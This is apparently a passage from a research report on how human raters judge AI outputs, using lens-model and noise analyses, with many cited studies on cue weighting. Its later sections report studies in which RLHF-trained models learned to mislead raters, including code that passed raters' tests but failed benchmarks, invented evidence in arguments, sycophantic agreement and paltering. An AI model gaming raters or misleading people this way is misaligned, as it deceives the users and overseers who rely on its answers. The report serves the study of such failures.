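The row on tone matters most for AI ratings. In the worked example, tone accounted for 31% of the variance in the rater's scores (0.56²) and had no relation to quality. If every rater gave tone the same weight, they would agree, and a study of their disagreement would not reveal the problem. In the BIN model this variance is noise, even if the rater responds to tone identically every time, because noise in that model means variance unrelated to the outcome.

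### Noise in forecasting tournaments

Satopää and colleagues applied the BIN model to forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers tested three ways to improve the forecasts. Training was a tutorial on probability, teaming let forecasters debate each other's predictions, and tracking put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the "superforecasters", into elite teams for the next year.

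The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) for forecasts made 30 days before a question closed. The reductions are percentages of the comparison group's score, and the last column divides the reduction from noise by the total.

| Intervention | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
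|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teaming, untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teaming, trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Tracking, compared with trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every gain, but it dominated only in training. Its dominance there was a surprise, because the designers had meant the tutorial to correct biases such as neglecting how often similar events happen. The tracking result is weaker evidence about what an intervention can do, because superforecasters were chosen for their earlier accuracy and a very noisy forecaster was unlikely to qualify. Superforecasters' actual Brier score was also about 40% lower than that of trained teams (0.08 compared with 0.14), while the model accounts for a drop of only 33%.

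Noise in the BIN model includes stable reliance on irrelevant cues, so some of the gain from training could be a gain in knowledge, in the lens model equation's sense. Some of it could also come from more moderate probabilities, since overconfidence is part of noise in the BIN model. These improve a Brier score but would not change which of two answers a rater prefers. The gain from training therefore doesn't show that AI raters mainly need to become more consistent.

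The forecasters also knew that events would settle every question and that the organisers would score them, whereas raters of AI outputs often have no such check. The tournaments still make it plausible that training or discussion would reduce noise among raters too. To find out whether those raters had become steadier or had stopped trusting the wrong cues, researchers would have to show them some answers twice and record the cues, and the BIN analysis did neither.

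## Estimating the components from ratings of AI outputs

To estimate the components for real raters, a developer needs outputs whose true quality someone can establish, and raters who each judge a few hundred of them. Most existing data lack one or the other. Arena has votes but no criterion to check them against. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had a criterion, since they knew which of their news texts a language model had written, but their 2,318 judgments came from 1,054 people. That is about two judgments each, far too few to fit a regression to any one person.

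### Choosing a criterion

For code and mathematics, the easiest criterion to apply is a set of hidden tests, which neither the AI system nor the rater has seen, but a patch can pass all of them and still leave a security hole. Experts can verify a wider range of outputs, although they may share the raters' mistakes. Later outcomes, such as whether engineers had to withdraw a patch within three months, are closest to what a developer cares about, but they take time to observe and exist only for patches that someone approved. If the raters' approvals decided which patches went live, the analyst can't tell how many of the rejected ones were sound. Testing a random sample of the rejected patches would let the analyst estimate that number.

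Errors in the criterion can be mistaken for other problems. If a fifth of the criterion's variance is random error, accuracy and task predictability both fall to 89% of their true values (the square root of 0.8), while knowledge and consistency stay the same on average. The task then looks less predictable than it is. Systematic errors are worse because they change the weights in the criterion's regression. For example, if the hidden tests never check security, a rater who rightly marks down insecure code will seem to lack knowledge.

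### Listing the cues

Whoever measures the cues should not know the ratings or the criterion. A program can count words or detect a quotation, but a person or a language model has to judge whether the tone is confident.

Raters' explanations are one source for the list of cues. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers compiled expert readers' explanations of how they recognise AI writing into a guidebook, then gave it to a language model. The model was competitive with existing detectors on easier texts but did poorly on articles reworked to seem human, so the cues people can name may be useful but incomplete. Izydorczyk's dissertation shows how to model judgments of complex items when nobody knows the relevant cues beforehand.

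### Collecting the judgments

In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, each person made 88 judgments on average, but 25 or fewer in about a quarter of the settings. Raters of AI outputs need to make more judgments because the outputs have many cues. A workable plan is for each rater to score 300 different answers and then, at least a week later, score 60 of them again without being told they are repeats. The repeats measure test-retest reliability, and the delay makes raters less likely to remember their first scores.

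The answers should be a random sample of those the raters see in their normal work. Brunswik called this representative design, and Kaufmann and colleagues regret that many studies cite him without following his method. An analyst who picks only difficult answers, for example, will underestimate task predictability in normal work.

The order in which raters see the answers also affects their scores. According to *Modeling sequential context effects in judgment analysis*, experts making prognostic judgments drifted toward their own previous responses, independently of the cues. An ordinary regression treats this drift as noise. Showing each rater the answers in a different random order keeps the drift from favoring particular answers. If the analyst records the order, they can also add the previous score to the regression as a predictor.

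### Too many cues for too few judgments

A regression always finds some chance patterns in the data, and it finds more of them when there are many cues and few judgments. If n is the number of answers, k the number of cues and R² the true squared correlation, the squared correlation in the fitted data is on average about

1 − (1 − R²)·(n − k − 1)/(n − 1)

If a rater scores 60 answers at random, a regression of her scores on 20 cues gives an R² of about 0.34, which corresponds to a consistency (R_s) of 0.58. She would look moderately consistent even though she had ignored the answers.

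The next table applies the formula to the rater from the worked example, assuming that the analyst records 20 cues instead of two.

| Component | True value | Typical estimate, 60 answers | Typical estimate, 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge (G) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

The estimate of knowledge (G) is too low because the estimates of task predictability (R_e) and consistency (R_s) are too high. When residual agreement (C) is zero, the chance patterns in the two regressions are unrelated, so the average product of the two predictions stays at about 0.336. The analyst divides this product by the inflated R_e and R_s to get G. With only 60 answers, a developer would overestimate how badly this rater needs training and underestimate how much her scores drift. If C isn't zero, the estimate of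 G also includes some of it.

Cross-validation reduces the inflation. The analyst fits the weights on nine tenths of the answers, predicts the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every answer has been predicted from weights fitted without it. All answers to the same question should stay in the same tenth, because otherwise the weights can fit features of that question and predict its held-out answers better than they would predict answers to a new question. Cross-validated values tend to be slightly too low because weights fitted on limited data are imprecise, so the true value usually lies between the cross-validated and uncorrected values.

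Small samples also make it hard to tell which cues a rater ignores. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* warns that a judge may still use a cue whose weight is not statistically significant. Suppose a cue has a true weight of 0.20 in the scores of a rater whose consistency is 0.70. With 60 answers and 20 uncorrelated cues, the usual 5% test would detect the cue only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 125 answers.

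### Comparisons and yes-or-no decisions

When raters compare two answers, the analyst can use the differences between the answers' cues. If D_1 is the value of the first cue in answer A minus its value in answer B, and so on, a logistic model of the rater's choices is

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + w_1·D_1 + … + w_k·D_k))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with each answer's score replaced by a weighted sum of its cues. The constant a measures any preference for the answer in position A. A second logistic model uses the same differences to predict which answer is actually better, and G is the correlation between the two models' weighted sums across the pairs. If the criterion is correctness, the second model can be fitted only to pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. When 60% of answers are correct, random pairing produces such a pair 48% of the time, so the developer needs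 about twice as many pairs or has to choose them deliberately.

For yes-or-no decisions, the cues themselves replace the differences, and the constant accounts for the rater's leniency. This solves the problem of the lenient reviewer whose high approval rate lowered her correlation with the truth.

The logistic model treats each choice as the weighted sum plus random variation with a variance of about 3.29 (π²/3). If V is the variance of the weighted sum, then

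R_s = √(V / (V + 3.29))

and the same formula gives R_e from the model of the criterion. A consistency of 0.70 corresponds to a V of 3.16. When the weighted sum favors one answer by a standard deviation, such a rater chooses that answer 86% of the time. The drawback is that the lens model equation now depends on the logistic model being right. An ordinary regression on choices coded as 0 and 1 keeps the equation exact, but then even a perfectly steady rater can't reach an R_s of 1. With normally distributed cues the limit is about 0.80.

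Response times can add information that a yes-or-no answer lacks. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* presents a lens model that uses both choices and response times. Its test data came from two experiments in which 258 people each made 246 yes-or-no judgments from four cues.

*Whose Alignment?* shows how logistic models work with many cues. The researchers took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues. They fitted one logistic model to the court's decisions and one to each of ten language models' decisions, with a penalty that keeps weights from growing too large. They compared each language model's weights with the court's by cosine, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Telling the lowest-scoring model in words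 which cues the court weighted heavily raised its cosine to about 0.70.

The cosine equals G when cues are standardised and uncorrelated, but the two can differ greatly when cues are correlated. The earlier rater who went by tone alone had a G of 0.60 because tone and tests were correlated, but her cosine would be 0, which correctly shows that she ignored the tests. However, estimates of separate weights become unstable when cues are strongly correlated, so both measures are worth reporting.

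### Fitting all the raters together

Researchers usually fit a separate regression to each rater and then average the values of G. *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy*, a preprint by Leipold et al., argues that this can severely bias conclusions about how well people use cues. It proposes a hierarchical model, which estimates all the raters' weights at once and treats each rater's weights as drawn from a common distribution.

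Suppose that one rater's own data yield an estimated weight of 0.56 for tone, with a standard error of 0.10. Among all raters, the average weight is 0.30 and the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.10. Because the standard error equals the standard deviation, the hierarchical estimate for this rater is halfway between 0.56 and 0.30, at 0.43. If the rater had made more judgments, the estimate would be closer to the rater's own data. Pulling the estimates toward the average removes much of the chance variation that would otherwise distort G.

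In the preprint's simulations, the hierarchical estimates of G were markedly more accurate, especially when the analyst had left out a cue, an interaction between cues or a curved relationship. All three omissions are likely with AI outputs. The choice of method also mattered in the preprint's reanalyses of people's judgments of how healthy foods are and of their own memory. For a developer, the main drawback is that the estimates for a rater with few judgments will be close to everyone else's, so the method can't reliably identify an unusual rater from a short trial.

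### Inconsistency or an unmodelled rule

R_s can be low because the model leaves out a rule the rater follows, even if the rater is consistent. Izydorczyk's dissertation covers one such case, in which people combine rules with memories of particular examples. A rater may mark down an answer because it resembles an earlier one that turned out to be wrong. She might mark it down every time she sees it, but a weighted sum of tests and tone would not predict her rating.

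We can use the repeated answers to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose Maya and Tom both have an R_s of 0.70, so the cues explain 49% of the variance in each rater's scores. Also suppose Maya's test-retest reliability is 0.80 and Tom's is 0.52.

| Share of variance in the scores | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the recorded cues (R_s²) | 49% | 49% |
| Stable, but not in the model (reliability − R_s²) | 31% | 3% |
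| Inconsistency (1 − reliability) | 20% | 48% |

If Maya and Tom both have an accuracy of 0.336, making each perfectly steady would divide that accuracy by the square root of the rater's reliability. Maya's accuracy would rise only to 0.38, and Tom's to 0.47. Using the lens model equation alone, the analyst would have estimated 0.48 for both. For Maya, the analyst should look for missing cues or a more complex rule before paying to make her steadier.

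### Mistakes and values

Suppose a rater keeps choosing confident answers over tested ones. She would make the same choices whether she wanted correct answers and mistook confidence for a sign of correctness, or simply liked confident answers.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, they could not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

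Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. The explanation that a person is fully rational and wants to do exactly what they do is about as simple as possible, but it leaves no room for mistakes. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse and always plans badly. In the rater's case, this would mean that she wants hesitant answers and chooses wrongly every time. The simplicity part of the argument is only semi-formal, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to write it down. But the argument does show that collecting more ratings won't show which explanation is right. The observer needs an assumption about what people want or how they err, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on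 them.

In a lens model study, this assumption comes from the choice of criterion. A low G is a failure of knowledge if the developer asked raters which answer is correct, but it may reflect taste if the developer asked which answer they liked better. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses the wording of the task to make the same assumption for language models. The researchers asked a model to answer an economic survey as an adviser to a household, rather than as a respondent with its own preferences, so that they could count violations of economic theory as mistakes.

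Past decisions are a risky criterion for the same reason. *Whose Alignment?* also compared language models with a bank's old credit decisions. The weights that best reproduced those decisions included 0.16 for sex and personal status and 0.13 for being a foreign worker, not far from the 0.17 for length of employment. A high G with this criterion would mean that a judge agrees with the bank, including in its discrimination.

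### A worked application, with language models as judges

Laubrock's study of German chat messages gives an example of these estimates. The criterion, whether a message came from a human or an AI, was known for all 300 messages because students wrote 61 of them and two language models wrote the other 239. Laubrock scored each judge by the relative probability it gave to the answers "AI" and "human", averaged over both orders of the two options.

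With 34 cues there were only about nine messages per cue, and R_e fell from 0.56 to 0.40 under cross-validation. The formula for chance patterns would give an estimated true value of about 0.47. In a second task, the judges decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. This task had 1,600 reviews and 15 cues, or about 107 reviews per cue, and cross-validation lowered R_e only from 0.56 to 0.55.

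The values of G between −0.49 and −0.61 came from models that had gone through post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Before post-training, G was already −0.53 for one of the four models and much closer to zero for the other three. A fifth model, OLMo 2, however, reached +0.37 after its first stage of post-training. On the hotel reviews, G ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. All the post-trained models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail were almost unrelated to the truth (0.03), and made no use of first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue.

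Low task predictability can't explain these failures. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and the classifiers weighted the cues in the right direction, with a G of 0.69 to 0.78 on the chats. Because they were trained on the correct labels, their success shows only that the information was present in the models. People in a separate experiment also did well, rating the AI message as more AI-like in about 82% of random pairs of one AI message and one human message.

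Laubrock read each model's probabilities directly, and these are practically identical every time a model is given the same prompt. An R_s below 1 therefore reflects cues or rules missing from the regression rather than inconsistent judgments, whereas for human raters it could reflect either.

No full analysis of human raters exists yet, but the experiment behind the 82% figure, which is being prepared for publication, has the messages, the truth and the human judgments that one would need. The closest other study, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), examined the written reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. It measured 50 patterns in these texts, plus their length, then regressed both the average human rating and the accuracy of the forecast on these cues and compared the weights. This measures the shared part of raters' knowledge, but averaging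 hides how consistent each rater was. The raters did differ, since two raters' scores for the same texts correlated at only 0.33 on average.

### Finding out what an intervention changed

A developer who tries a remedy, such as a training course or a new rating page, can use the same kind of data to find out which component it improved. The developer should randomly assign raters to work with or without the remedy and have both groups judge the same new answers.

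A gain in consistency raises test-retest reliability. A gain in knowledge improves even the average of many raters, where most of the inconsistency has already cancelled out. A gain in task predictability also improves the accuracy of the best possible judge working from the same evidence. The table shows the pattern for a group of raters like the one in the worked example. It assumes that the raters all use the same weights, that C is zero and that any variation in their scores that the cues don't explain is inconsistency.

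| Change | Test-retest reliability | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of the average of 25 raters | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Consistency rises from 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Knowledge rises from 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Task predictability rises from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

A single rater's accuracy rises in every case, so we can't tell from it what changed. Greater consistency and greater knowledge raise it by almost the same amount here, but only greater knowledge makes the average rating much more accurate.

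Each test can mislead when used alone. Raters who start scoring by length will become more reliable but probably less accurate, so a rise in reliability is an improvement only if accuracy doesn't fall. Averaged ratings can fail to show a gain in knowledge when raters make different mistakes, because averaging already cancelled many of those mistakes before the gain. The analyst then has to compare G for individual raters, preferably with a hierarchical model.

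The accuracy of the best possible judge is the hardest component to estimate. A cross-validated regression of the criterion on the cues can approximate it, but will miss evidence that the cues don't cover. The alternative is to measure the accuracy of an expert who has plenty of time but sees only what the raters see. Suppose that a written critique of each answer makes ordinary raters more accurate. If the critique doesn't make the expert more accurate, it probably helped raters notice flaws that were already visible. If the expert improves too, the critique probably added evidence that the answer did not contain.

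## How raters weigh cues wrongly

A rater can lack knowledge (G) in three ways. She may not know that a cue matters, such as the test results in a technical answer, and so never look at it. She may give weight to a cue that doesn't matter, such as a confident tone. Or she may lack the subject knowledge to interpret a cue she sees. For example, an answer may quote an error message that rules out the setting it recommends, but only someone who knows the database would notice.

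These failures need different remedies, since a rater can be told to ignore tone, but an instruction can't teach her how a database works. The lens model equation does not separate the two. If the analyst did not record a cue, a rater's failure to read it lowers residual agreement (C) instead of G.

Most studies of these failures measure how strongly a cue influences raters, not G itself, and only some also check whether that influence is justified.

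### Telling human writing from AI writing

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) is the study that comes closest to a full lens model analysis. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50% to 52% of the time. Paying people for correct answers made almost no difference.

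Although their accuracy was close to chance, the readers agreed with each other slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they were responding to some of the same cues. The texts also contained some cues that could help identify AI writing. A separate group of 1,300 crowd workers marked whether texts were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A rule that labelled a text as AI-written if at least one in three of these workers had found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time.

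The rule used two or three people's opinions of each text, so a single reader using the same cues would probably do a little worse. Even the rule raises accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Low task predictability therefore probably explains much of the readers' poor performance, and poor knowledge explains some of the rest.

Jakesch and colleagues then used the same features of the texts in two regressions, one predicting the readers' verdicts and the other predicting the true authorship. The percentages in the table are changes in the odds that readers judged a text to be AI-written, or that AI actually wrote it.

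| Feature of the text | Readers took it as a sign of | It was actually a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI (+10.5%) | AI (+23%) |
| Repetition | AI (+8%) | AI (+47%) |
| Grammatical errors | AI (+5%) | A human (−15%) |
| Long words, rare word pairs | AI | A human |
| First-person speech, family topics | A human | Neither |
| Greater length, focus on the past | A human | Neither |

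Readers knew that repetition was suspicious but gave it much too little weight. They took grammatical errors as evidence of the wrong kind of author and trusted first-person speech, which had no significant relation to authorship. The regression on their verdicts predicted only 57.6% of new verdicts correctly, so readers must also have been inconsistent or used cues the researchers had not recorded.

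A cue that is useless in one task can be valid in another. In the hotel reviews that Laubrock studied, first-person pronouns were the best single sign that a review was fake (correlation with genuineness: −0.33). A rater therefore can't safely give a cue the same weight in every kind of output.

People also do much better on some outputs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time when judging whether a portrait was a photograph or an AI image. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. The older adults were no more inclined to answer "real", so the age groups differed in sensitivity (d′), not in threshold.

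### Confident answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers, excluding refusals.

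| Tone of the answer | Errors reported by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, but the researchers found more. The rise the researchers found, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be chance, because their sample had only about 60 answers for each style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain some of the rise. Still, nothing in the sample suggests that assertive answers deserved the extra trust.

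Low task predictability is an unlikely explanation, because the instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers seem to have relied on tone instead. This is an inference from the design, since the study did not record what each worker looked up.

Workers may have neglected complex language as a cue. The researchers found errors in 25.0% of the answers written in simple words and 18.6% of those in complex language, while the workers found them at nearly the same rate in both (5.1% and 4.4%). But the gap between the researchers' two figures amounts to only about four answers.

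Raters' impressions of one quality also affected their judgments of another. When Hosking and colleagues paired answers with the wrong requests, workers correctly rated the answers as less relevant. They also reported more factual errors, even though the facts had not changed and they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Missing subject knowledge

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested non-expert raters with 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user states a false belief and asks for a comment. One reply explains why the belief is wrong, while the other agrees with the user. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

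Five crowd workers without internet access chose between each pair of replies. They tended to prefer the true reply, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which the language model Claude 2 assigned a higher probability of being true. Flattery alone can't explain the mistakes, because they were judging replies to someone else's belief.

The raters' error was a failure of knowledge, even though the ban on looking things up might suggest a problem of task predictability. Someone who knew the subject could have picked the true reply from the same page. Repeating the experiment with expert raters would test this reading and show whether some agreeing replies were persuasive enough to fool experts.

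### Length, formatting and agreement

Most evidence on style comes from large preference datasets, which show what influences raters but usually not whether the raters were wrong. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers chose the more helpful of two replies. They used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness, and then used a logistic model to predict the workers' choices from these features.

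The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but workers also favored truthful replies, other things being equal. The analysis does not show how often workers chose a false reply, because it included no independent record of which replies were correct.

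Researchers who list features in advance can miss important ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used seven datasets to train a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network that can find recurring differences between paired answers. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
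|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These effects are large. But Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so their results can't show that formatting leads raters to accept false answers. The researchers also warn that the features predict preferences but may not cause them. For example, annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, probably marked down mentions of sustainability because the topic was irrelevant to the requests, rather than because they disliked it.

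Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer answers, but only until repetition became a problem. They also cite a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' verbose, chatty style. This finding comes closer to showing that raters made a mistake, because the errors could be checked, but the figures do not separate the effect of length from that of tone.

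A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), does examine whether agreement with the user was deserved. It used a language model to grade about 42,000 examples in which a user made a claim, judging whether the claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a test on 299 examples, the model matched the majority verdict of three human judges 92% of the time.

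The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less.

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement mainly where it was appropriate. On Arena, the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. These claims differ in topic as well as validity, and the study did not hold other features, such as length, constant, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the results show that the effect of agreement depends on who rates and in what setting. Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF workers only imagined themselves as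 the user.

A simple weighted sum also handles agreement with the user badly, because agreement should count in an answer's favor when the user is right and against it when the user is wrong. An analyst who gives agreement the same weight for all claims will get an average that describes neither case. A rater needs to know the subject to tell whether the user is right.

### Superficial cues that deserve their weight

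Raters who like lists and headings are not necessarily making a mistake. Formatting can make an answer easier to use, and a developer who asks people which answer they prefer should count that as an advantage. Preferring paragraphs to lists isn't wrong either, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the Community Alignment annotators do, against the general trend.

Votes against refusals on Arena are harder to classify as errors. Movva and colleagues confirmed that answers with a strong refusal feature were correctly refusing toxic requests, often while the rival answer supplied unsafe content. The voters may have chosen what they wanted, so their votes are errors if the developer's criterion is safety but accurate if it is voter satisfaction. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers who scored overall quality "according to whatever criteria they feel are important" marked answers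 down much less for factual errors than for refusals. They may have cared less about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them.

Style can also be valid evidence of truth. A language model might word its answers more confidently when it is more likely to be right, and raters would then be right to use confidence as a cue. The experiment on assertiveness can't rule this out, because the researchers set the tone by instruction, which broke any natural link between tone and accuracy. It shows that raters still trust a confident tone when it is no longer informative. To learn whether tone is informative in ordinary answers, researchers would need a representative sample of them, as Brunswik recommended.

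This objection also limits the conclusions we can draw from the experiment on misconceptions, since few ordinary answers are the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. But training on human ratings similarly pushes ordinary answers to be more persuasive, which can make a once-valid cue unreliable.

### How training makes cues unreliable

A model trained to please raters learns to produce whatever they reward. If they reward a cue, the model can earn a high score by giving answers that deserve it or, often more easily, by adding it to answers that don't.

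In the first example's 200 technical answers, a passing test accompanied 80 of the 120 correct answers and 20 of the 80 wrong ones. Suppose raters approve every answer with a passing test, and the developer trains the model on their approvals. The model learns to write tests that are easy to pass. Passing tests now accompany 110 of 120 correct answers and 60 of 80 wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 50% to 85%, although the answers are no better. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, rises from 25% to 75%. The validity of a passing test falls from 0.41 to 0.23.

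The raters' rule has not changed, but it no longer suits the task, and teaching them a new one may recover only part of the lost accuracy. Suppose that quality depends on two uncorrelated cues: tests, with a weight of 0.60, and quotations from the manual, with a weight of 0.40. A rater weighs them in the same proportions with a consistency of 0.80, so her knowledge is perfect and her accuracy is 0.58. Training the model then makes the tests worthless as a cue. Task predictability (R_e) falls from 0.72 to 0.40, her knowledge falls from 1 to 0.55, and her accuracy falls to 0.18. If she learned to ignore the tests, her accuracy would rise to 0.32. New weights would recover about a third of the loss, and recovering the rest would require new evidence.

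*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real raters, using two tasks with known answers. On QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

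The researchers trained one version of the QuALITY model with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the effect on the raters' judgments.

| Task | Approval (percentage points) | Error rate | False positive rate |
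|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. According to the paper's abstract, the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. The first row also contains an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% raters would expect from tossing a coin. That suggests the arguments misled raters rather than just giving them too little information.

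Raters did not put in less effort after training. On APPS they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. But several signs that they relied on had become less useful:

- Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the student's tests.
- Incorrect programs contained fewer of the common slips that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, which made students rely more on tests.
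- Arguments for wrong answers had sometimes contradicted themselves. After training they were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing.

In one pair of programs, the trained model's version passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's. Wen and colleagues did not calculate the validity of these cues before and after training, so the loss of validity is inferred from such examples and from the higher error rates.

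The main dispute is about the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only a shortened passage, and about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The model could hardly learn to be correct, so learning to persuade was the main way left to increase its reward.

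Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They then kept the newer model and their other changes, but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not increase at the expense of correctness, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text.

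The critique has limits too. It repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human study. On APPS, its evidence is that the original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critique also accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information because this is realistic for human evaluation, although their paper had not mentioned it.

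The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training usually has this effect, and the size of the increases is probably a poor guide to other systems. The finding that real people approved more wrong answers from these models still stands. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often. Both teams' results therefore suggest that the danger is greatest when training rewards convincing wrong answers as much as correct ones. If raters lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, this can happen even when the code has no faults.

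Two other studies support this less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF in a test called Marketplace. The share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48% to more than 80%, but the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

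A developer can exploit raters' weights without retraining a model. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers on their readers' verdicts and used the classifiers to select AI-written texts that readers would take for human. New readers judged 65.7% of these texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written. First-person speech and family topics did not indicate human authorship even before the selection, so the selection exploited weights that were already wrong.

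Optimising for approval does not make every cue unreliable, however. Sharma and colleagues selected answers with Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on human preferences, and found that some forms of sycophancy became less common. Other forms increased during reinforcement learning, but the language model was already sycophantic before this stage, so ratings were probably not the only cause.

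## Training, feedback, expert raters and critiques

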